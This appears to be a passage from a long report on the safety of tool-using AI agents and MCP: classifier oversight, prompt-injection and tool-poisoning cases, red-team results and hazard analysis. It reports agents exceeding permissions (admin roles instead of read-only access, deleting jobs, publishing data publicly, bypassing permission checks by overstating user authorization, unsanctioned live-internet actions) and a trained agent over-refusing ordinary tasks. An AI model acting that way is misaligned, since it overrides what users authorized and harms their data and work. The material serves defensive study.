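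The Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier tested users' attention directly. Only 13.6% of its 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show the dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

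In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges too risky. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate did not fall.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding human review after the automatic check would have stopped few more commands in this experiment.

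Auto mode is Anthropic's product, and the company published these figures in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had none of their own data at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Clearly dangerous commands are also easy for a classifier to recognize, whereas permission mismatches often involve commands that would be proper in another task, such as deleting a volume or paying a vendor.

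Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing different kinds of tasks, and because a model graded the harm.

Auto mode's classifier has access to the user's request, which an outside service lacks, so it can compare an action with what the user asked for. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. Auto mode also checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code to it, which is directly relevant to leaks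 like the one through GitHub's server.

Its accuracy on less obvious cases is uncertain. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of a test on ambiguous tasks, reports that an earlier version failed to block 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the automatic check is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

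People may do better with fewer, more meaningful decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety, but users are at least not approving plans automatically. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For that advice to work, people would have to review those changes far more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts. The experiment did not measure whether they do.

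## Which of these hazards belong to no single developer?

Who caused a hazard, who could most easily remove it, and who is liable for the loss are separate questions that often have different answers. For example, if a people-search service's schema omits the search terms the service accepts, an agent may wrongly report that nobody holds a particular job. The service's developer caused the problem and can fix it with one line, but the loss falls on whoever acts on the report. Whether that person can recover anything depends on contracts and the law.

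Who caused a hazard and who must repair it are separate questions, especially when there is an attacker. Someone who hides instructions in a tool's description will not remove them, so a party that did nothing wrong has to make the repair. That party may resist, because the repair can look like an admission of fault. In a 2026 dispute about how the Model Context Protocol starts programs, the two sides spent much of their effort answering different questions.

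### What each party can see and change

A party can remove a hazard only if it can find out about it and controls something that matters.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in training and tests | How well the model reads results and resists hostile text | The tools, documents and credentials in a particular deployment |
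| Protocol maintainer | The specification, the official development kits and the flaws people report | The rules and the kits' defaults | What each application does with them |
| Tool publisher | Its own code and the calls that arrive | Schemas, descriptions, error messages and undo periods | The user's request and the other tools in use |
| Host developer | How the application builds the context and handles calls | What the model and the user see, and which calls need approval | The servers' code, and which servers people will connect later |
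| Deployer | The tools, data and credentials it has combined | Which of them to keep, and how far to isolate them | The inside of the model and of other people's servers |
| User | Their own purpose, and whatever the host displays | The request, and the answer to an approval prompt | Most of the context |

The user knows the purpose of the task, but the tool publisher's program carries out the action without that information. Only the host has information about both the purpose and the action. The host's developer wrote it before anyone chose the tools, so it runs a combination of tools that the developer never examined.

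### Hazards with one cheap repairer

Misunderstood answers mostly belong to the tool's publisher, who can list the accepted values in a schema or add a unit to a field's name. The publisher doesn't need to know which model will call the tool or what other tools the agent has.

Some other hazards are just as easy to assign to one developer. When two servers offer email tools with the same name, the host's developer can make sure the application calls the one the model chose. When Alibaba Cloud's service returned requests addressed to the agent, the company could stop sending them, and it promised to do so.

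The July 2026 revision of MCP created a new hazard of this sort. It removed sessions, which had linked successive calls. According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that a handle is just a string in the conversation. Hostile text could supply one to the agent or get the agent to reveal one, and a poorly secured server would accept it as authorization to continue someone else's work.

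Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, infers this risk from the design. He recommends validating the handle on every request instead of trusting the conversation it came from. The server's developer is well placed to do this, since the server issued the handle and can record who it was for.

### Hazards that appear only in the combination

Other hazards have no single developer who can fix them, because no publisher can see the condition that makes them dangerous. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which an agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server provided a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's knowledge.

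The developer of the WhatsApp server could have tested it thoroughly and found nothing, because the danger came from a malicious server that was absent from the tests. The attacker caused the harm, and removing the malicious server would have ended it. But only the deployer chose to combine the two servers, and the malicious server's description looked harmless at the time.

The same structure can arise when every publisher is honest. Suppose three publishers each run a server that supplies a different one of the three abilities Willison warns about. GitHub could add its Lockdown mode because its own server had all three, but none of these publishers could add an equivalent, because none knows what the other two have supplied.

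Responsibility for permission mismatch is also shared. A service can offer narrower credentials or delay deletions, the deployer can choose the credential, and the host can compare a call with the user's request. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that before July 2026, companies had no clean way to decide whether a particular agent was authorized to make a particular call for a particular user, because they also had to reconstruct the session's contents. It expects the new release to make such decisions easier. That would help a company keep one employee's agent away from another's files, but identifying the user does not establish what the user wanted done.

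Model developers, host developers and deployers also share responsibility for preventing prompt injection. Model developers can make it rarer, but they can't decide what an agent can access when it follows an injected instruction. The host's developer can build controls on data flow, but those controls depend on labels for the deployer's data, and only the deployer knows which documents are secret.

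### A dispute about starting local servers

MCP lets a host communicate with a server on the same computer through standard input and output (STDIO), the channels that programs use to exchange text. The host starts the server by running a command from its configuration, so anyone who can write that configuration entry can start a program on the computer. The host finds out whether the program is an MCP server only after starting it.

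In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that many products let people who shouldn't have access write that entry. Its report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, traces the problem to the official development kits, which pass the command to the operating system without restricting it. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and got a test server into 9 of the 11 registries they tried.

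Many of the affected products had a settings page where a person could enter a command to start a server. Some required no login, and one let anyone register an account. In Windsurf, a programming assistant, hostile web content led the agent to add the command to the configuration, and Windsurf started the new server without asking the user.

The 200,000 in the title is an upper estimate. OX counted just over 7,000 servers reachable from the public internet. The 150 million downloads measure how widely developers use the software, and many of those developers give outsiders no access to the configuration.

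OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January. Flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* relays the replies from OX's full report. According to that account, Anthropic answered that starting a program this way was an explicit part of how STDIO servers work, and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX also says that Anthropic left it to developers to sanitize the input and did not object to publication. LangChain, which makes a library for building agents, also held application authors responsible. FastMCP, a library for building servers, replied that the protocol's specification calls for this behavior.

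The maintainers explain in their security policy, as summarized in Model Context Protocol, that "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The development kits don't protect the host and a local server from each other, and the maintainers stress that the connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the program it starts. Anyone who runs the server with fewer privileges than the host has to enforce that separation themselves.

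This reasoning covers a host and a program that somebody meant to start. But in the products with open settings pages, a stranger could decide what to start. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic amended its policy after OX's first report to advise caution with STDIO, but did not change the code.

### Who received the vulnerability records

Software companies track known flaws through CVE records, numbered entries in a public catalog. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives record numbers for 12 products, including Windsurf, LiteLLM, Flowise and DocsGPT. It also lists five records from other researchers' separate reports of the same underlying problem. All of these records are for particular products or packages, and none is for the protocol or its official development kits.

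OX's announcement listed three of ten products as patched, six as only reported, and one, Upsonic, as having added a warning. The patched label may overstate DocsGPT's fix, since the advisory describes a repair to the company's own website but still lists the latest downloadable version as affected.

The advisory also names 13 projects and companies, including Anthropic, LangChain, Google's Gemini-CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, that rejected the report on the grounds that the behavior was expected. Some argued that their product exists to let users run code. Others said they supplied only the connection, or that the code ran inside a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data but notes that an attacker could still use the computing power for free.

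All the programming assistants OX examined, except Windsurf, asked the user to click to allow the change to the configuration file. Their makers don't consider a change the user has allowed to be a vulnerability. OX objects that the user may allow the edit without knowing what it contains.

One of the five earlier records concerns MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, which accepted unverified input that could cause commands to run on the computer. The NSA notes that version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The fix is consistent with the maintainers' position because it changed the application that accepted the input and didn't change the launch mechanism.

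### Repair at the source or in each product?

OX's case for a repair at the source rests mainly on cost. A single change in the official kits would reach every project that uses them, whereas the alternative is to persuade hundreds of maintainers one at a time, and seven of the ten products in OX's announcement were not yet patched. According to flyingpenguin, OX made four proposals:

- start servers only from a declared manifest instead of an arbitrary command
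- block high-risk programs by default
- make developers turn on a "dangerous mode" before a launch command can include changeable input
- have registries require manifests signed by a developer whose identity they have verified

Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, is OX's best evidence against leaving the work to developers. Its makers had already restricted launch commands to an approved list, but OX got around this because a program on the list could start other programs. flyingpenguin concludes that filtering in the application can't make up for the design. The author also uses the post to promote his own security gateway, and OX sells products that detect the flaw it reported.

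But the Flowise case also counts against OX's second proposal, which is to block dangerous programs in the kits. That would run into the same difficulty, because many legitimate servers start through the programs that got around Flowise's list.

The most detailed argument for the other side appears in a reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The commenter, FoxtrotMichael-1, who develops agent software, argues that checking launch commands would either break legitimate ones or limit developers to a small set of commands. The commenter adds that the checks would achieve little, because an attacker who supplies both the command and the server can move the harmful code into the server. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, bdtechtalks describes the vendors' broader argument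 that a universal standard should be flexible and put few limits on what developers can run.

The commenter is right about a hostile server that someone installs from a registry. A harmless-looking command can start a harmful program, and the registry is better placed than the development kit to keep that program out. The argument is weaker for the settings pages, where the kit could have refused changeable commands unless the developer deliberately allowed them. OX's "dangerous mode" would make the developer decide whether outsiders should be able to supply a command, so it would not need to tell good commands from bad ones. Some developers would turn it on without much thought, and existing products would need changes, but it seems the best of the four proposals.

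Anthropic can therefore be right that the application developer made the mistake, even if OX is also right that changing the kits would be the easiest way to prevent many such mistakes. The CVE records don't settle either point, because they are meant for identifying which product to update.

Even when products share a launch mechanism, different parties have to make different repairs. Windsurf's developer could require approval before starting a new server, and the operator of a public website could close its settings page to strangers. Responsibility for "the source" is also split between two organizations. Tom's Hardware reports that the Linux Foundation has governed the protocol since December 2025, while Anthropic still maintains the reference development kits.

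### Where the written duties fall

The protocol's maintainers had assigned some duties for local servers before OX's report. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), now final, covers applications that install a local server with one click. The application must show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and start nothing until the user approves. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such consent dialogs.

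Under the rule, the host's developer is clearly responsible for displaying the warning. The user then decides whether to approve the command, and Delimarsky acknowledges that people may approve a malicious one despite the warning. The rule also does little on a settings page open to strangers, where the person who sees the warning may be the attacker.

The November 2025 specification requires still more of users, who must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations" (Model Context Protocol). Hosts must obtain consent before sharing a user's data with a server. A user could give informed consent to one calendar server, but it is hard to see how anyone could understand every operation that several servers might perform together, particularly when the application hides the details of each call.

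Industry and government guidance recognizes the combination as a problem. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) has separate threat categories for failures to distinguish instructions from input and for faults in the design of trust boundaries and privileges. The NSA warns against treating the risks as isolated problems to patch at one interface. It describes how mistaken assumptions at one stage can spread to others, and calls for changes throughout a system's life, from protocol design to monitoring in use.

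NSA divides that whole-system work among several parties. Most of its recommendations are for organizations that adopt MCP, some are for developers of clients and servers, and it leaves the protocol's future to implementers, researchers and standards bodies working together. The document is advice and does not itself determine who pays for a loss, though a court might use such guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

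The MCP project's process for handling reports has a similar limit. It treats a problem as a vulnerability when it comes from a flaw in the specification or the official kits. If several kits share the flaw, their maintainers coordinate the repair. This suits a shared defect, but a hazard between two sound servers involves neither kind of flaw.

The project has a Security Interest Group that could discuss such a hazard. As Model Context Protocol describes it, the group maintains a shared picture of threats, from checking a server's identity to auditing what the server did. It passes each validated piece of work to the group responsible for it, such as those for transports, registries or tool annotations. A combination hazard has to become a change to one of these parts before anyone can work on it.

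### Does the deployer own the combination?

One simple answer is that the deployer is responsible for the hazards of combining tools and data, because the deployer chose the combination. A company decides whether to give one agent access to private files, public web pages and an email account. It can also reduce the risk without waiting for anyone else, by removing a tool or narrowing a credential's permissions.

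Evidence suggests that many deployers neglect precautions they could take. Kale cites a scan in late April 2026 that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, and the protocol requires no authentication by default. OX found 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, a program that flyingpenguin describes as designed for local use. Whatever one thinks of the launch mechanism, the people who deployed those copies could have kept them off the public internet.

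NSA's recommendations show how much a well-equipped deployer can do without help from the model's developer. The deployer can choose servers that are still maintained, run them on its own machines, and keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data. It can also limit each tool to the files and networks that tool needs, filter outgoing connections, and search its own network for unapproved servers.

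The objection is weaker where the deployer lacks information. The NSA reports that a server's abilities or access to data can often change after approval without further approval, so even a careful review may no longer describe the server accurately. Many servers also log little or nothing. After a loss, the deployer may be unable to work out which text or tool led to the action, which makes it harder to show that someone else is responsible.

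Deployers can also remove a faulty part more easily than they can repair it. A company with programmers can edit an open-source server, or put a gateway in front of a closed one to check its traffic. The NSA considers gateways that can interpret MCP traffic limited and still maturing. A company using a closed server usually has to ask the publisher to correct a misleading description or an incomplete schema. It can disconnect the server in the meantime, but then it loses the service.

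The July 2026 revision makes requests self-contained, so a company can check every call at a central gateway, but it also gives deployers more work. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the release as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Kale warns that a company's network tools won't detect some of the new risks, because those risks arise inside the application. A company could inspect every request and still miss a handle that its agent picked up from a hostile document.

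It is reasonable to hold deployers responsible for which tools they combine and which permissions they grant. But they can't fix these hazards alone, because they depend on publishers to describe tools accurately and announce changes, and on hosts to show what an agent is about to do. Much of the NSA's advice also assumes an organization with a security team. Someone who connects two servers to an assistant on a laptop is also a deployer, but usually has no gateway and nobody to read the logs. That person depends far more on defaults that other people chose.

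## What does testing before release find, and what does it miss?

Someone who connects two servers to an assistant on a laptop relies on tests that other people ran. Model developers and makers of host applications attack their own products before release, fix what fails, and test again. Aircraft engineers once worked in a similar way, but they found many of the faults in flight.

### Fly-fix-fly

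Before the 1940s, designers dealt with the obvious hazards of a new aircraft, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. *The History of System Safety* describes this "fly-fix-fly" approach as trial and error that worked best with low, slow aircraft. Investigators looked for the cause of each accident, and their findings eventually went into standards and regulations. According to Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, this made identical accidents less common, but only after someone had suffered the first one.

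The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. It usually blamed the pilots, but it could not do so when ballistic missiles blew up, because they had no pilots.

The Air Force wanted its Atlas and Titan missiles quickly, so contractors built the missiles and their launch sites while testing and crew training were still under way. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one part. Leveson (2013) writes in *An Introduction to System Safety* that, as a result, many interface problems went unnoticed until it was too late. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four had exploded in their silos during operational testing.

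Those tests exposed serious faults, but the missiles were already in the ground. Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole system after less than two years, although it had planned to use it for at least ten. The Department of Defense concluded that fly-fix-fly was too expensive and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable. The Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety program, and in 1966 the department began requiring such programs on all development and modification contracts. Engineers now had to look for hazards from the earliest design stage, when Leveson estimates they make 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety.

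### The case for testing agents

An agent can fail thousands of times in a test environment without hurting anyone, whereas a failed missile test could destroy a silo. Tests of agents can also be very cheap. Li and colleagues spent less than $8 on their entire study of silent failures, including calls to 27 vendors and the use of 12 models.

There is also no good substitute for testing a language model, because nobody can work out from its design how it will respond to a particular sentence. Leveson, a leading advocate of analysis in advance, accepts that when scientists know little about a new technology, people can learn about it only by experiment, but she says the experiments must not endanger the public.

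Tests have recorded large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, in the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

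| Agent and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, automatic review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The 0.09% is in some ways more impressive than the zero, because with the checks bypassed, no second model reviewed the agent's actions. The models themselves must have resisted nearly all the attacks.

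The test favored the models in one way, because Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, while a determined attacker would refine them against the model they wanted to fool. It was harder than normal use in another, because the agents browsed through a simple connection without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser tools. The 720 runs covered only 72 situations, with ten runs of each.

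System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show the same trend. The card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by the company blog Digital Applied (2026), gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside company's injection benchmark, though its overall resistance to attacks on agents was about the same as earlier models'. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. These are strong results, but even a 0.41% success rate matters when an attacker can try hundreds of times for almost nothing.

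Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison reports that all of the about 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions prohibited it from revealing credentials, running commands or sending data elsewhere in response to anything in an email. The result surprised Willison, but he points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

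In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, which worked in most of a small number of runs (Crosley, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*). Trajectory Labs' scenarios could measure resistance only to the kind of attack they contained, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

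Developers also use adversarial training, in which a red team (people or programs playing the attacker) collects successful attacks and the developer trains the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training on a larger collection of attacks produces a safer agent.

RL-Hammer and PISmith are published programs that each train a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeds. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282.

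The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 different tasks. They used three attack methods that were not in the training and recorded the success rate of whichever method worked best. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of safe behavior. The table also includes attacks collected by PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

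| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith supplied more attacks for both models, but in three of the four comparisons, training on them left the agent easier to hijack than training on RL-Hammer's attacks did. Only the first gap is large, at 19 tasks against 11, and the others are one or two tasks out of 40. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages describe known weak spots.

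He and colleagues think repetition is the likely explanation. Once an attack-writing model finds a trick that works, it can keep earning rewards by using it on every task. Both programs encourage variety but measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their program could satisfy this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

To test the explanation, the researchers used a language model to identify the strategy behind each attack, then scored how well the strategies collected so far accounted for attacks from outside the collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving, or drifted down, early in training. PIPETTE gives an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new strategy, and its score reached about 0.60.

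This explains why thousands of extra attacks might add little protection. It is less clear why they would make the agent worse, since both older programs repeated themselves. PIPETTE collected the most attacks for Qwen3-4B (8,299) and produced the safest agents, so size was not harmful in itself. He and colleagues caution that the collections also differed in how the programs sampled them. As Zorz points out, when a company advertises tests against thousands of successful attacks, it is still fair to ask how many were really the same attack.

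An agent can also do well on an attack test by giving up whenever it sees something suspicious. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15.46% after. A developer who measured only successful attacks would have missed this drop.

Fixes based on known attacks can also work against attacks the developer has not seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier and gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again on a second set that Anthropic never saw. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo created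 both sets, though, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble other people's attacks.

### Tools that behave as documented

Many agent tests use simulated tools. This is reasonable for prompt injection, where the tool only has to deliver the hostile text and the tester wants to know how the model responds. Simulated tools are a poor way to find misleading tool output.

According to Li and colleagues, simulation came into use because the ToolBench benchmark relied on real web services, which made it unstable. Its successor, StableToolBench, stores responses and uses a language model to simulate the services. But a simulator working from documentation returns responses that fit the documentation, and no documentation mentions that the service will ignore a badly punctuated filter. A simulated people-search service would have no basis for accepting "51-200" and then returning records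 for companies of every size, so the agent would pass a robustness test that never included this failure.

The argument is strongest for simulators that rely on documentation. Stored responses come from real services. Another simulator, MirrorAPI, learned from requests and responses at more than 7,000 real endpoints. Either might reproduce a silent failure, but only if someone had sent the malformed request and recorded the response.

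Adding faults to a simulation helps only with faults somebody has listed. AgentNoiseBench uses a language model to disrupt simulated tools in five ways, such as returning incomplete responses or redundant information. Li and colleagues note that none of the five produces a plausible response that ignores part of the request.

Tests that use live tools can still miss interface failures. MCP-Bench connects agents to 28 real servers, but it scores whether the agent reached the right answer and does not check whether the tool's output matched the request. If a tool silently dropped a filter and the answer came out wrong, the benchmark would count that as the agent's error.

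Database size also affects what a test can show. Li and colleagues checked whether services always ignored any of 19 free-text fields. Nine appeared to be ignored, but only two of those cases were conclusive, both with more than 246 million records. The other seven searches returned between 2 and 50 records, too few to show whether the filter had any effect.

Li and colleagues could safely use live services because their calls only read data. A tester can't send thousands of malformed refund requests to a real payment company, or delete a customer's database to find out whether the provider will restore it. Developers are therefore most likely to simulate the tools that can do the most damage.

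Testing agents on the live internet can create risks of its own. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access for a test of hacking ability, with the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. According to the institute's report, as quoted by Willison, the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts, and some of these actions targeted real people and organizations. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

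### After the test

A test result applies to one combination of model, tools, descriptions and permissions, and any of these can change after release. For example, the Codex figures may have been out of date when Anthropic published them on 7 August. Anthropic noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review the week before, which could change the results.

Replacing the model can make an agent less safe, even if the new model is more capable. In the tool-poisoning tests described earlier, Mistral Large 3 carried out attacks about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. After a deployer approves a tool, its publisher can rewrite the tool's description or change the underlying program without changing the description.

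Testing before release also misses problems caused by later changes in permissions. Hardy's compiler was safe until the staff gave it permission to write to the directory that held the billing records, so no test of the earlier version could have found the problem. Users of programming agents often make similar changes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode.

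Commercial aviation has the same difficulty despite its very low accident rate. Leveson writes that accidents now happen when the design, operation or environment changes and the original safety assumptions no longer hold. Regulators therefore keep checking those assumptions after an aircraft enters service. She adds that people often discover gradual, unplanned changes only after a tragedy.

One remedy is to repeat the tests after every change, but the deployer has to know that something has changed, and a publisher may not announce it. Repeating the tests is easy for some tools. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models so often wrote identical requests that only 44 of their 815 tool calls were distinct, and the researchers say that repeating the tests after a repair takes minutes.

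### What low attack rates leave out

Injection is unusually easy to test for. The tester decides what the attacker wants, so a program can check whether the agent did it. Testing for a misunderstood answer requires someone to know what the tool should have returned, and testing for a permission mismatch requires someone to write down what the user meant to authorize, including limits the user never thought to mention.

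Making a model more resistant to injection does not fix a misleading tool. In the people-search trial by Li and colleagues, eleven of the twelve models failed at nearly the same rate, regardless of maker, size or price. All of them stopped failing when the schema listed the accepted terms.

Resistance to injection does not ensure that an agent will respect its permissions. A review of Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports better resistance to injection but also finds that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around broken permission checks to finish a task, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had apparently read no hostile text.

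Ordinary work inside a company can reveal such problems before they reach customers. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default. In one session, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand computing units and delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's classifier blocked both attempts, which arose from real tasks and permissions. However, a list of blocked actions can't show how many similar ones the classifier allowed.

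Analysis in advance can consider combinations that nobody has assembled yet and actions too dangerous to try. The US Navy's program to prevent flooding in submarines is an encouraging example. Leveson reports that the United States had been losing a submarine every two or three years in peacetime, but lost none covered by the program in its first 57 years. But the program also relies on audits, training and continued inspection, and it concentrates on one well-understood hazard. The Navy created it in response to an accident, the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963.

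Analysts also miss things. Leveson says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed everything could be foreseen. Experts foresaw that a premature touchdown signal could destroy Mars Polar Lander, but they did not work out how the software would produce one. Leveson argues that if they had known the sequence of events, they would have had enough information to change the software.

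Tests sometimes find problems that nobody was looking for. Li and colleagues had no automatic check that could catch models searching for used cars instead of certified pre-owned ones. They found the error because they gave the models ordinary requests, ran the searches on a live service, and knew what the answers should be.

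## How can a hazard analysis of the whole agent be done before deployment?

Unlike testing, a hazard analysis can begin before the agent exists, because it starts with the losses people want to prevent and works backward to how they could happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this in four steps, which Leveson and Thomas explain using the wheel brakes of an airliner.

### The four steps of STPA

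The analyst first lists losses and hazards. A loss is damage to anything the people involved value, such as a life, an aircraft or private information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it toward a city is not, because engineers can't control the wind. The handbook advises keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "brake failure".

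One hazard for the airliner is coming too close to other objects on the ground. A narrower version is slowing down too little after landing. The analyst restates each hazard as a constraint that would prevent it, which for the narrower hazard is a minimum rate of slowing after touchdown.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines give commands, what they control, and what information comes back. In an aircraft, for example, the pilots command an automatic brake controller, which operates the brakes, and sensors report how fast the wheels are turning. Each controller chooses its commands using a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. An arrow means only that one part can send a command to another, and the command may still get lost or be wrong. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as two controllers that can give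 the same part conflicting commands.

In the third step, the analyst looks through the commands for unsafe control actions. The handbook gives four ways a command can be unsafe.

| How the command is unsafe | Example from the brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking after landing, although automatic braking is on |
| The controller gives it | Braking during a normal takeoff |
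| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each entry has to state the context, because braking is dangerous during takeoff and necessary after landing. The analyst includes an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work when it is needed. Each entry then becomes a rule for the controller, such as never braking during a normal takeoff. Thomas, who wrote this part of the handbook, describes the four categories as provably complete. This means only that every unsafe command fits one of them, so the analyst still has to identify the contexts, such as takeoff, in which a command is unsafe.

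The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. For example, the brake controller might fail to brake after landing, even with no broken parts, because its process model is wrong. The model might show the aircraft as already stopped if the wheel sensors briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working. Or it might show the aircraft as still in the air if the wheels slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly to signal touchdown. The analyst also looks for cases where the controller gives the right command but the brakes don't carry it out, for instance because of a wiring error. To cover security, the analyst considers how an attacker could forge, alter or block the commands and feedback.

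The handbook describes a 2012 accident in Moscow that resembled the wet-runway scenario. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which redirect engine power to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

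The people-search service's empty results were a similar kind of misleading feedback. STPA at least allows for such problems, which an analyst looking only for broken parts would probably miss.

### A medical appointment in a work email

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools. Its example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send email.

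A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to their calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to the afternoon, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment, although the user had approved only the new time. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools work as intended.

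Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about a change. The researchers next look for behavior that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email. They then decide which losses matter enough to address, and write two requirements:

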